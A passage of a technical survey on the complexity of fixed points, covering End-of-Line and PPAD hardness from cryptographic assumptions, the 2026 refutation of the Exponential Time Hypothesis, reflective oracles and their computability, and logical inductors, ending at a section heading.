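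A deterministic algorithm needs nearly 2ⁿ queries to solve End-of-Line if it can learn about the graph only by querying a vertex v for S(v) and P(v). Suppose an opponent makes up the answers as the queries arrive. If v is the last known vertex on the path from the zero string, the opponent names a successor that has not come up before. If v is off the path, the opponent declares it isolated. Each query uses up one vertex, and the opponent never has to reveal an end as long as unused vertices remain.

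An opponent can't predict the coin flips of a randomized algorithm, but a path that visits all the vertices in random order makes the search almost as hard. After q queries, the algorithm has found the end with probability on the order of q/2ⁿ. With n = 100, a trillion queries succeed with probability of about one in 10¹⁸. Xi Chen and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2007 that randomization hardly helps for Brouwer functions either. For a fixed number of dimensions d and a grid with m points along each side, both deterministic and randomized algorithms need roughly mᵈ⁻¹ queries to find a fixed point. For the triangle with 6 million cells along each side, that means millions of evaluations, which is far fewer than the 36 trillion cells but still exponential in the number of digits.

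There are similar results for games. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Aviad Rubinstein's proof that, in games with many players and two actions each, finding even a rough approximation to an equilibrium requires exponentially many queries about payoffs. It also cites a theorem by Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein that if each player starts out knowing only their own payoffs, the players must exchange exponentially many bits to find such an approximation, even if they can flip coins.

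None of this rules out a fast method that reads the code. For example, a function might return 1 for one secret string of n bits and 0 for all others. Someone who can only try inputs needs about 2ⁿ attempts to find the string, but if the program works by comparing its input with the string, anyone who reads the code can see it. The theories give reflective agents one another's source code, so a lower bound that covers these agents has to hold even for methods that read the code.

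### Hiding the end of a path in plain view

Cryptography offers ways to publish a program while keeping something it determines hard to compute. One source of such programs is iterated squaring, which starts with a number x and repeatedly squares it modulo M, a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can compute the result of T squarings directly by simplifying the exponent 2ᵀ, but nobody knows a general shortcut without them. If T is too large to do the squarings one by one, they form a chain with a known start, an easy next step and an end that is hard to find.

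Turning this chain into an End-of-Line instance requires a way to recognize its members. Otherwise any number could start its own path, and that start would count as a solution. So every state carries a short proof that it belongs at position i of the chain. In Krzysztof Pietrzak's protocol, the prover supports the claim that T squarings lead from x to y by supplying the halfway value μ. This leaves two claims of half the length, from x to μ and from μ to y. A random number r merges them into a single claim that T/2 squarings lead from xʳμ to μʳy. With a suitable M, merging almost never turns a false claim into a true one. After log₂ T rounds, the remaining claim is about a single squaring, which is easy to check.

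A circuit has no verifier to pick r, so the Fiat–Shamir transformation computes r by hashing the claim. The proofs must also be easy to update from one position to the next, and it must be infeasible to find two acceptable proofs for the same state, because the second would create another path.

The remaining obstacle is the predecessor circuit P, because stepping backwards along the chain would require taking a square root modulo M, which is as hard as factoring M. The solution is to keep some earlier states in memory, which computer scientists describe as a game with pebbles on the positions of the chain. A player may place or remove a pebble at position i + 1 only while there is one at position i, and position 0 always counts as occupied. A player with two pebbles can reach position 3 by placing them at 1 and 2, then removing the one at 1 and placing it at 3. Every move is also allowed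 in reverse, so the whole sequence can run backwards. With k pebbles a player can reach position 2ᵏ − 1, so 60 pebbles cover a chain of more than 10¹⁸ steps.

A vertex of the End-of-Line instance is now a list of pebbled positions, with the state and proof for each. S makes the next move in the game and P takes back the last one. Strings with an invalid proof are isolated vertices. The vertex at the end of the path has a pebble on the last position, so finding it gives the result of all T squarings. The only other solutions contain a false state whose proof passes the check, and finding one would mean breaking the proof system.

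### The assumptions behind the hard instances

Different constructions of such chains rest on different assumptions. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues review them in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026), a paper on monotone functions. The earliest, by Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen in 2015, used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour and size a scrambled version came from. The scrambled successor program contains a secret key and signs the next position only when given a valid signature for the current one. At the time, nobody knew how to build such obfuscation from standard assumptions.

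A more familiar basis is learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many linear equations modulo q, each slightly off. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the list. Ruta Jawale and colleagues showed in 2021 that PPAD is hard if even subexponential-time algorithms can't solve LWE. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that polynomial-time algorithms can't solve LWE, because it uses LWE just to make the Fiat–Shamir step secure and gets the long chain from iterated squaring. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) replaces iterated squaring with an assumption that certain computations with limited memory are hard on average.

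In 2023, Yael Kalai, Alex Lombardi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan showed that hardness also follows from an assumption about the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which is to distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random element of a suitable group, given gᵃ and gᵇ. Their result again assumes that no subexponential-time algorithm can solve the problem.

In 2026 Arka Rai Choudhuri based average-case hardness of PPAD on the short integer solution problem, or SIS. Given a random matrix A, the task is to find a nonzero vector x of small integers such that Ax = 0 modulo q. For the one-row matrix (3, 5) and q = 7, the vector (1, −2) works, because 3 − 10 = −7. Nobody knows a fast way to find short solutions when A has many rows. For suitable parameters, solving random instances is at least as hard as approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case, an unusual guarantee that *Beyond LWE* (2026) traces to a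 1996 paper by Miklós Ajtai. According to Batziou and colleagues, Choudhuri's construction does not need public-key encryption, but the version they use for their own lower bound also assumes that searching for a planted solution takes exponential time.

A polynomial-time method for two-player equilibria would break at least one assumption in each of these constructions. Breaking even one construction would be surprising, and breaking all of them at once would be much more so because they don't all depend on the same mathematics. For example, a large quantum computer would break iterated squaring and Diffie–Hellman, but nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm for LWE or SIS. The hard instances are also easy to generate at random, which worst-case hardness doesn't require. But cryptographers designed these instances to be hard, so they provide little evidence about the games that agents would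 ordinarily play.

### Hardness from a random function

*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, November 2026) needs much less structure, assuming only that everyone can query the same random function. Such a function is easy to evaluate and hard to invert, but it is not enough for public-key encryption, at least if the construction uses it as a black box. The paper proves that an efficient procedure can generate PPAD instances on which any algorithm with polynomially many queries has only a negligible chance of success, even with unlimited computation between queries. Earlier results in this setting needed a further assumption, such as that counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is hard on average.

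The proof also builds its hard instances in a new way. The verifiable chains described above lead to problems with a single path, along which a known quantity always increases. Fleming and colleagues show that polynomially many queries to the random function always suffice to solve such problems, given unlimited computation between queries. In their hard instances, the random function instead assigns labels to the points of a huge network, and the task is to find a group of linked points whose labels satisfy a given condition.

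No real computer has access to a truly random function. If a public hash function is used instead, the instances probably stay hard, but the proof no longer applies. It is still unknown whether a well-studied cryptographic assumption can replace the random function.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Evidence that a problem can't be solved in polynomial time doesn't show how much time it takes. For NP-complete problems, the usual assumption about running time was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses with at most three variables each can be made true. According to ETH, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps.

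ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A second followed within a day, in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had found and which comes with a computer-checked proof. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

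2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, but that is enough to refute ETH. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the speedup comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a sum over bit strings on the links of a network with K nodes, and computes the sum recursively. Each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes the method can handle and multiplies each bit's contribution to the exponent of the running time by 1/√2. Starting from two nodes, t levels give K = 2^(2ᵗ) and a factor of (1/√2)ᵗ = 1/√(log₂ K).

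Neither algorithm has any practical use. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's proved bound beats the best older methods for general 3-SAT only when the number of variables reaches 2 to the power 2.2 trillion, and lowers this threshold to 2 to the power 8.6 billion. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. But lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their basis, which raises the question of whether the lower bounds for fixed points have too.

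### What is left of PPAD-ETH

PPAD-ETH is the counterpart of ETH for fixed points. Deng and colleagues use the form in which End-of-Line requires 2^(N/polylog N) steps, where N is the combined description length of S and P, and "polylog N" is some fixed power of log N. Researchers use PPAD-ETH to derive quasi-polynomial lower bounds for approximate equilibria.

This allowance for logarithmic factors turns out to be essential. A circuit only a few times larger than S and P can check whether a vertex v solves an End-of-Line instance. One can write that circuit as a 3-SAT formula with about one variable per gate, and then find the bits of v one at a time. The new algorithms therefore solve End-of-Line in

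2^(O(N log log N / √(log N)))

steps. They save a factor of √(log N)/log log N in the exponent, which is less than log N, so PPAD-ETH survives. Deng and colleagues make the same point. A stricter version without the allowance, such as the one in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026), is false if the size of an instance means its description length.

Measuring the problem's size by the length n of a vertex instead gives a different answer. Walking along the path takes at most about 2ⁿ steps. If the circuits have a description of length N = n², a saving of √(log N) in an exponent of n² still leaves an algorithm far slower than walking. Batziou and colleagues make this argument for single-path problems, where n is the number of bits in the quantity that increases along the path. They also show that a strong form of the iterated-squaring and Fiat–Shamir assumptions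 rules out 2^(o(n)) time for such problems. This gives the lower bound more support than a bare conjecture has, but it doesn't establish PPAD-ETH, because N can be polynomially larger than n.

For NP-complete problems, Brunner and colleagues suggest returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves the formula question in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps, where L is the length of a formula written as a list of clauses. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because their exponent still exceeds n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0 when n is large enough. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, for finding a round trip through all the points of a planar graph with n points, ETH ruled out 2^(o(√n)) time, and SH still rules out 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))).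 Bounds that depend on a logarithmic factor in the exponent no longer hold in full.

SH gives no lower bound for fixed points, since Megiddo's argument also counts against a reduction from the formula question to End-of-Line. PPAD-ETH does imply SH, by the translation into 3-SAT above. An algorithm for 3-SAT running in 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute both. Majdoddin proves that a family of methods that includes Anthropic's can save only logarithmic factors in the exponent, but OpenAI's algorithm is outside that family.

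ETH stood for 27 years, so the long failure to find a better algorithm is now weaker evidence for any exact exponent, including the one in PPAD-ETH. It has weakened less as evidence against polynomial-time algorithms, because the new algorithms are still very far from polynomial time. P versus PPAD appears to be open as of early December 2026. The autumn's papers on equilibria and fixed points still assume that PPAD is hard, or prove it only relative to a random function.

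## What does it cost to compute a reflective oracle?

The computation required depends on how many programs the oracle has to cover. For a short list of simple programs, finding the oracle's answer probabilities is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Covering every program that runs within a given time limit takes much more computation. No computer can produce an oracle that covers all programs, although a search can produce guesses that converge to one.

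### One fixed point for all programs

In a query (M, p), M is a machine that may flip coins and call the oracle, and p is a rational number. Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle reflective on a set R of queries if it obeys the rule from the liar example for every query in R: it answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, 0 if the probability is below p, and either at a tie. A reflective oracle obeys the rule for all queries. Separate calls are independent, even if they repeat the same query, so one number per query, the probability of answering 1, describes the oracle. Games need this independence because, if repeated calls always returned the same answer, a player in matching pennies could make the opponent's query, learn the opponent's move, and win every time.

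To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues treat two infinite lists of numbers as unknowns. The number query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p), and eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. They count a half-finished run as a program of its own, so every state that a program can reach has its own value of eval. Given any guess at all of these numbers, a set-valued function F returns every new guess that obeys the following rules:

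- The new query(M, p) is 1 if the old eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- If M halts with output 0 or 1, the new eval(M) is that output.
- If M's next step is ordinary computation that leads to state N, the new eval(M) is the old eval(N).
- If the next step is a coin flip or an oracle call, the new eval(M) is the average of the old values for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For an oracle call, the old value of query gives the weights.

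F meets Kakutani's conditions. Each rule restricts a coordinate to a single number or a whole interval, so the values of F are nonempty and convex. Each rule involves only a few coordinates and still holds in the limit of a converging sequence, so F has a closed graph. The space of guesses, a product of infinitely many intervals, is convex and compact. Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to such spaces in 1952.

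At a fixed point, induction on the number of steps shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0. If M always halts with one of these outputs, the two bounds are equal, so eval(M) is exactly the probability that M outputs 1. If M may run forever, eval(M) can lie anywhere between the bounds. For a program that only loops, the rules reduce to eval(M) = eval(M), which every number satisfies. The oracle in effect divides the probability that M runs forever between the outputs 0 and 1, which helps players who have to consider every possible program.

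### Agents that consult the oracle play an equilibrium

Suppose an agent must choose between actions 0 and 1. A program W(a) simulates what happens if the agent takes action a, and u is the resulting payoff, between 0 and 1. The agent can't simply run W many times and average the payoffs, because W may contain other agents that simulate this one. Instead, Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that runs W(0) and W(1) once each and then outputs 1 with probability

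(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2.

The machine E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent makes the single query (E, 1/2) and takes the answer as its action. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal.

In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and suppose the players choose heads with probabilities x and y. The first player's E outputs 1 with probability y, and the second player's with probability 1 − x. The oracle must make the first player choose heads if y is above 1/2 and tails if it is below, and the second player choose tails if x is above 1/2 and heads if it is below. The only consistent answers are x = y = 1/2. Each E runs the opponent's program, but that program makes only one oracle call and stops, so the simulations don't continue forever.

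Fallenstein and colleagues prove that any number n of such agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their n queries. For every equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

The oracle is therefore at least as hard to compute as an equilibrium. Rebuilding the addition gadget of Daskalakis and colleagues from two programs shows this directly. Suppose the oracle answers 1 to three queries with probabilities x, y and z. Program W picks one of these queries at random and makes it. W outputs the answer if it picked the third query, and the opposite of the answer otherwise. It therefore outputs 1 with probability (2 + z − x − y)/3, which is above 2/3 exactly when z > x + y. The third query is (Z, 1/2), where program Z makes the query (W, 2/3) and outputs the opposite of the answer.

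As in the original gadget, z must then be x + y, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1. Similar programs subtract, compare and multiply by constants, so a list of programs that make one oracle call each can encode any End-of-Line instance. Finding the oracle's answer probabilities for such a list is PPAD-hard, even if a close approximation is enough.

An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on. For three players with m actions each, this takes 3m(m − 1)/2 different queries. An exact oracle for these queries gives an exact equilibrium after some adding and multiplying. Even roughly estimating one probability in such an equilibrium is at least as hard as solving the square-root-sum problem. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) proves this even for three-player games with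 only one equilibrium, in which the probability is either 0 or almost 1. Telling these two cases apart is also at least as hard as deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. Repeated squaring can give the final number exponentially many digits. Allowing the agents' oracle to randomize at ties therefore doesn't make its other answers easy to find, even when they are almost certain to be 0 or 1.

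### Reading an oracle off an equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a converse for finite lists of queries. The list must be closed, meaning that its programs only make queries that are also on the list, and bounded, meaning that no program makes more than B calls. For a list of n queries, they construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions. In every equilibrium of this game, the choices of n of the players give correct answer probabilities for the list.

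Let the queries be (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ), and let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the i-th. The probability that Mᵢ outputs 1 is a polynomial Pᵢ(x), the sum of the probabilities of all the outcomes of its calls that lead it to output 1. The game has one main player for each query, who chooses 1 with probability xᵢ. Choosing 0 earns this player pᵢ, and choosing 1 earns Pᵢ(x) on average. The player's best reply is therefore 1 when Pᵢ(x) is above pᵢ, 0 when it is below, and any xᵢ when they are equal, which is the same condition that a reflective oracle's answers must satisfy.

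Repeated queries complicate this. If a program makes the same query twice and each answer is independently 1 with probability x, both answers are 1 with probability x². Using a main player's single choice for both answers would give x instead. Each main player therefore has B copy players, who choose independently. Each copy has an auxiliary player whose payoffs force the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player.

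Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability q and the copy chooses 1 with probability c. The copy earns a dollar if it makes the same choice as the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns a dollar if it chooses 0 when the copy chose 1 and the main player chose 0, or if it chooses 1 when the copy chose 0 and the main player chose 1. On average, the auxiliary player earns c(1 − q) by choosing 0 and q(1 − c) by choosing 1, a difference of c − q. If c were greater than q, the auxiliary player would choose 0 and so would the copy, making c = 0, which can't be greater than q. If c were less than q, both would choose 1, making c = 1, which can't be less than q. So c = q in every equilibrium.

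The smallest example that needs copies is the variant of the liar machine that makes its query twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. Here n = 1 and B = 2, so the game has five players. The main player earns 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it earns 0 if both copies choose 1, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − x². In equilibrium the two payoffs must be equal, which again gives x = 1/√2.

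A computer can't write out this number exactly, but it can imitate the oracle perfectly. It generates random binary digits and compares them one at a time with the digits of 1/√2, which begin 0.10110101. It stops at the first difference and answers 1 if the random digit is smaller. The answer is 1 with probability exactly 1/√2, and the comparison takes two digits on average. The same method works for every finite, closed and bounded list, because one can always choose answer probabilities that are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and a computer can calculate the digits of such roots. For these lists, irrational probabilities increase the computation needed to find an exact oracle but do not make it uncomputable.

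### How to write down the programs

Turning a list of queries into a game does not by itself put the problem in PPAD or FIXP, because the game may be far larger than the list. With 10 queries and two calls per program, the game has 50 players, and its payoff table has a row for each of about 10¹⁵ combinations of actions. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (2012) attributes this exponential growth to listing all payoffs, and studies games in which a circuit or a graph describes them instead.

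For reflective oracles, one can avoid the table by writing the conditions as a fixed-point problem. Let f replace each xᵢ by

min(1, max(0, xᵢ + Pᵢ(x) − pᵢ)).

The function f raises xᵢ if Pᵢ(x) is above pᵢ (unless xᵢ is already 1), lowers it if Pᵢ(x) is below pᵢ (unless xᵢ is already 0), and leaves it alone if they are equal. The fixed points of f are therefore exactly the correct answer probabilities. Since f is continuous, Brouwer's theorem is enough to prove that a fixed point exists for finite lists. For the original liar machine, f(x) = 1/2 for every x, so evaluating f once finds the answer.

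The exact problem is in FIXP if every Pᵢ has an arithmetic circuit of polynomial size. Such a circuit exists if the input lists each program's states and transitions and no run visits a state twice, because the rules for eval then give a few gates for each state. If no run makes more than one oracle call, each Pᵢ is a weighted average of answer probabilities and constants, so f is piecewise linear. Since the piecewise-linear part of FIXP equals PPAD, these programs have an exact oracle with rational probabilities, and finding one is PPAD-complete. A second call lets a program multiply probabilities, and the oracle's answer probabilities can then be irrational.

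The problem is harder if the input contains the programs' code rather than a list of their states, because a short program can have exponentially many states. For example, a program might choose random values for the n variables of a logical formula and output 1 if they make the formula true. It outputs 1 with probability 0 if no such values exist, and with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ otherwise. A query with a threshold of 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ therefore determines whether the formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem, even though the program never calls the oracle.

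For comparison, linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time when the input lists all payoffs. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues study games in which a circuit computes each payoff on request in *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*. Finding the exact value of such a game is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so finding the exact value has none either. A randomized algorithm can find approximate solutions in polynomial time if it can query a device that solves NP problems.

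### Programs with a time limit

The set of programs that finish within some time limit lies between a finite list and all programs. Appel's *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes an oracle for these programs. Such an oracle would be too powerful if each query simply included a number n and the oracle had to be right about programs that finish within some polynomial in n. Let T(n) be a program that simulates another program for n steps and outputs its result if it has one. If not, T(n) queries the oracle about T(2ⁿ). Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only about n steps, so T(n) stays within its own time limit while querying about a program with an exponentially larger limit. However long the simulated program takes to finish, some later T in this chain has enough time to complete the simulation, and its answer passes back to the first.

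Appel solves this by forbidding a program with limit n₀ from making a query with a limit n₁ > n₀. The time and query length of the whole chain of queries are then at most f(n) for some increasing function f. The corresponding complexity class contains the problems that a program can solve in f(n) steps with such an oracle.

Appel sketches two results about this class. First, with the oracle, programs with limited time can do as much as programs with limited memory, up to a constant factor. Each program in a chain simulates a few steps of a long computation, then queries the oracle about a program that continues from the resulting state. Second, the oracle can solve NP problems. A program guesses a random string and checks it, and a query with a tiny threshold shows whether any string would pass, as in the formula example.

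The post reports about two hours of work and has several gaps, listed in the discussion below it: the existence proof is not rigorous, the proof of the memory result is unclear, and there is no upper bound on the oracle's power. The existence proof looks repairable for a fixed limit. If one cuts off every run at the limit and answers 0 to every query that is too long, the remaining list of queries is finite, closed and bounded, so the game with copy and auxiliary players shows that an oracle exists. The argument about memory also works if the long computation always halts. The program for its last state makes no call, so the oracle must answer correctly about that state, then about the one before it, and so on back to the start.

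A crude upper bound is that memory exponential in f(n) is enough to compute this oracle. The number of queries of length up to f(n) is exponential in f(n), and their answers are the fixed points of an exponentially large circuit. FIXP problems need only memory polynomial in the size of the circuit, so the total stays exponential in f(n). The gap between this bound and the lower bound is wide.

If f is a polynomial, the memory result means that the oracle can solve every problem in PSPACE, which includes both PPAD and NP. The chain of programs behind this result contains no loop, and no program in it queries the oracle about itself. The extra computation is needed because short programs can describe exponentially many states, and it would be needed even if no program could refer to itself.

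### Why no computer can answer for all programs

No computer program can calculate every answer probability of a reflective oracle to within 1/4. Suppose one could. If a deterministic program makes no oracle calls and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle's answer to the query about it with threshold 1/2 equals the program's output, so rounding the calculated probability would give that output. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program D that performs this calculation on itself and outputs the opposite of the rounded result. D always halts, because the calculation does. The rounded result must then equal D's output, which contradicts how D was defined.

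Randomness does not help compute the oracle. If an ordinary randomized program always halted and produced the oracle's answers with the right probabilities, one could calculate those probabilities by following every sequence of coin flips far enough.

A reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that no program can reliably use reflective oracles to tell whether other programs halt. A reflective oracle has to distinguish programs that output 1 from programs that output 0, but it can answer either way about a program that never halts, so its answers need not reveal which programs never halt.

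The proof uses a procedure that computes one particular reflective oracle in the limit. The procedure lists all queries in a sequence and searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle of level k assigns an answer probability to each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. To test a partial oracle, the procedure runs each program in those queries for up to k steps. When a program calls the oracle, it receives each answer with slightly less than the assigned probability, and otherwise the run ends without an output. The run also ends without an output if it reaches the step limit or makes a query outside the first k. The test can therefore only underestimate how often a program outputs 0 or 1. If the underestimate for output 1 is above the query's threshold p, the partial oracle must always answer 1 to that query. If the underestimate for output 0 is above 1 − p, it must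 always answer 0. The procedure rejects any partial oracle that breaks these rules.

If a partial oracle passes, the procedure looks for one at the next level that covers one more query and changes the earlier probabilities by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If none of these passes, it goes back a level and tries another partial oracle. The search never runs out of candidates, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a partial oracle that passes at every level. This step relies on the existence theorem, and therefore on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each level has only finitely many partial oracles, so the procedure revises its choice at each level only finitely often, and the final choices form a sequence that converges to a reflective oracle.

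Not every reflective oracle is computable in the limit. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one can choose arbitrary answers about a program that never halts, including answers that follow no computable pattern, and then extend them to a full reflective oracle. The limit-computable oracle is therefore one of many, and which one the procedure finds depends on the order in which it tries the options.

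### What limit-computability buys

A limit-computable function has an anytime algorithm, one that can be stopped at any point to give a preliminary answer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proposes that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable, although versions that come within ε of the optimal payoff are. Agents with a limit-computable reflective oracle are also limit-computable, even when their environment contains other agents of the same kind.

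This was the main step towards solving the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player chooses the best reply to their own beliefs, and those beliefs give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from the class.

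It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best reply whatever probabilities a player assigns to the strategies in the class. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of all strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, best replies can fall outside it. In general, a player who considers every strategy in a class needs more computing power than any of those strategies uses.

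A reflective oracle removes this difference in power. Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that programs can compute with access to one fixed oracle. Some of these programs never produce a move, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every program counts as a strategy. A player can find a program's probability of making a given move without running it, by querying the oracle with thresholds that halve the range each time. A program in the class can therefore make predictions that give weight to every strategy in the class. The best reply to those predictions is also in the class, because the player can find it with queries that compare the values of two actions.

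Wyeth and colleagues use this class to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in every computable repeated game. They note that the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues had not fully stated or proved this result. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the present round end up choosing heads about half the time, even though their decision rule does not require them to randomize.

Bayesian players can fail if they don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Both start out convinced that any other behaviour would probably lead to zero reward forever, so neither experiments. Thompson sampling avoids this by having each player pick an environment at random according to their current beliefs, act optimally for it over some period, and then pick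 again. Such strategies are limit-computable, and in every computable game the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response approaches 1.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that if nature adds a small random real number to each payoff, players in games like matching pennies almost never learn to predict each other. Rational players randomize only when two actions are exactly equally good, and the random numbers almost always break such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that this doesn't rule out their result, because their class is countable and so doesn't include arbitrary real payoffs, and because the oracle can adjust the probabilities it fills in until the two actions are exactly tied. Their players therefore need the oracle to be exact, which is what makes it hard to compute.

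*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this approach to agents that are part of the universe they predict. It defines an oracle for predictors that consider universes containing predictors like themselves, and proves that such an oracle exists for a wide range of starting beliefs, including those that favour simple universes.

### Can one approximate it arbitrarily closely?

Wyeth and colleagues state in their abstract that a computer can approximate their solution "arbitrarily closely". Under their definitions, all their positive results are about limit computability, which allows approximation only "to arbitrary but unknown precision". This is weaker than what they call estimability, which requires that a program can calculate the function to within any error chosen in advance.

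Reflective oracles cannot be estimable, because the program D above rules out computing the answers even to within 1/4. The search eventually meets every error bound, but no computable rule can determine for every query how long to run it. If such a rule gave a level after which the guess stays within 1/4 of the final answer, one could run the search up to that level and get the answer to within 1/4, which D rules out.

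Errors can also last a long time in simple cases. If a program counts to a trillion and then outputs 1, a partial oracle that wrongly answers 0 to the query with threshold 1/2 passes every test until level k is above a trillion, because until then the test ends before the program produces any output. The search is also very slow. A single partial oracle of level 10 can have about 121 million possible successors at level 11, even though level 11 covers only 11 queries.

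The convergence theorems apply to players who follow the limiting strategies exactly. A real player has to act on the guess available at some finite level, and the theorems don't establish how well it does. Two players who stop at different levels may also be using different oracles, but the theorems assume they share one. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they think it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

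## What does a logical inductor pay to set its prices?

A logical inductor is computable, unlike a reflective oracle for all programs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that outputs a finite list of sentences and their probabilities each day. Each list is an approximate fixed point, which the algorithm finds by trying one list after another. No fast method can replace this search for every possible trader unless every problem in PPAD can be solved fast. The search is only part of the algorithm's computation, and some of the rest would remain even if finding fixed points took no computation.

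### The logical induction criterion

A logical inductor needs a source of theorems, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. One example is a program that on day n lists every sentence with a proof from the axioms of arithmetic of at most n characters. The inductor's probability for a sentence is its price for a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and it must both buy and sell at that price.

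Many sentences stay undecided for a long time, so the definition must value a trader's shares before their payoffs are known. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem listed by then true and follows the rules for connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader exploit the market if the trader's strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

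Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day t, the trader has risked about t/2 dollars by then. From that day on, it gains 50 cents on every share, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B has a proof. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

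### Orders written as formulas

A trader's orders have to change continuously with the day's prices, because there may be no stable price if they jump. For example, a sentence might assert that its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader might buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. No price is stable in this case, because the trader either buys or sells at every price.

For each sentence, a trader in this market submits a formula that gives the number of shares it would buy at any prices, with negative numbers for sales. The market maker needs a formula, rather than a fixed order such as "buy three shares", because it has to work out how the trader would respond to prices before setting them. Formulas may combine current and past prices and rational numbers using only continuous operations: addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and the reciprocal 1/max(1,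 x), which never divides by zero.

For example, a trader might know only that A and "not not A" are equivalent. If their prices are V and V′, it can buy V′ − V shares of A and sell the same number of shares of "not not A", so that it buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. It profits from any difference between the two prices without knowing what A means.

A formula can also define intermediate values and reuse them, which makes it an arithmetic circuit much like the ones that define FIXP. Such circuits can describe very complicated functions in little space.

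### Prices that leave a trader nothing to gain

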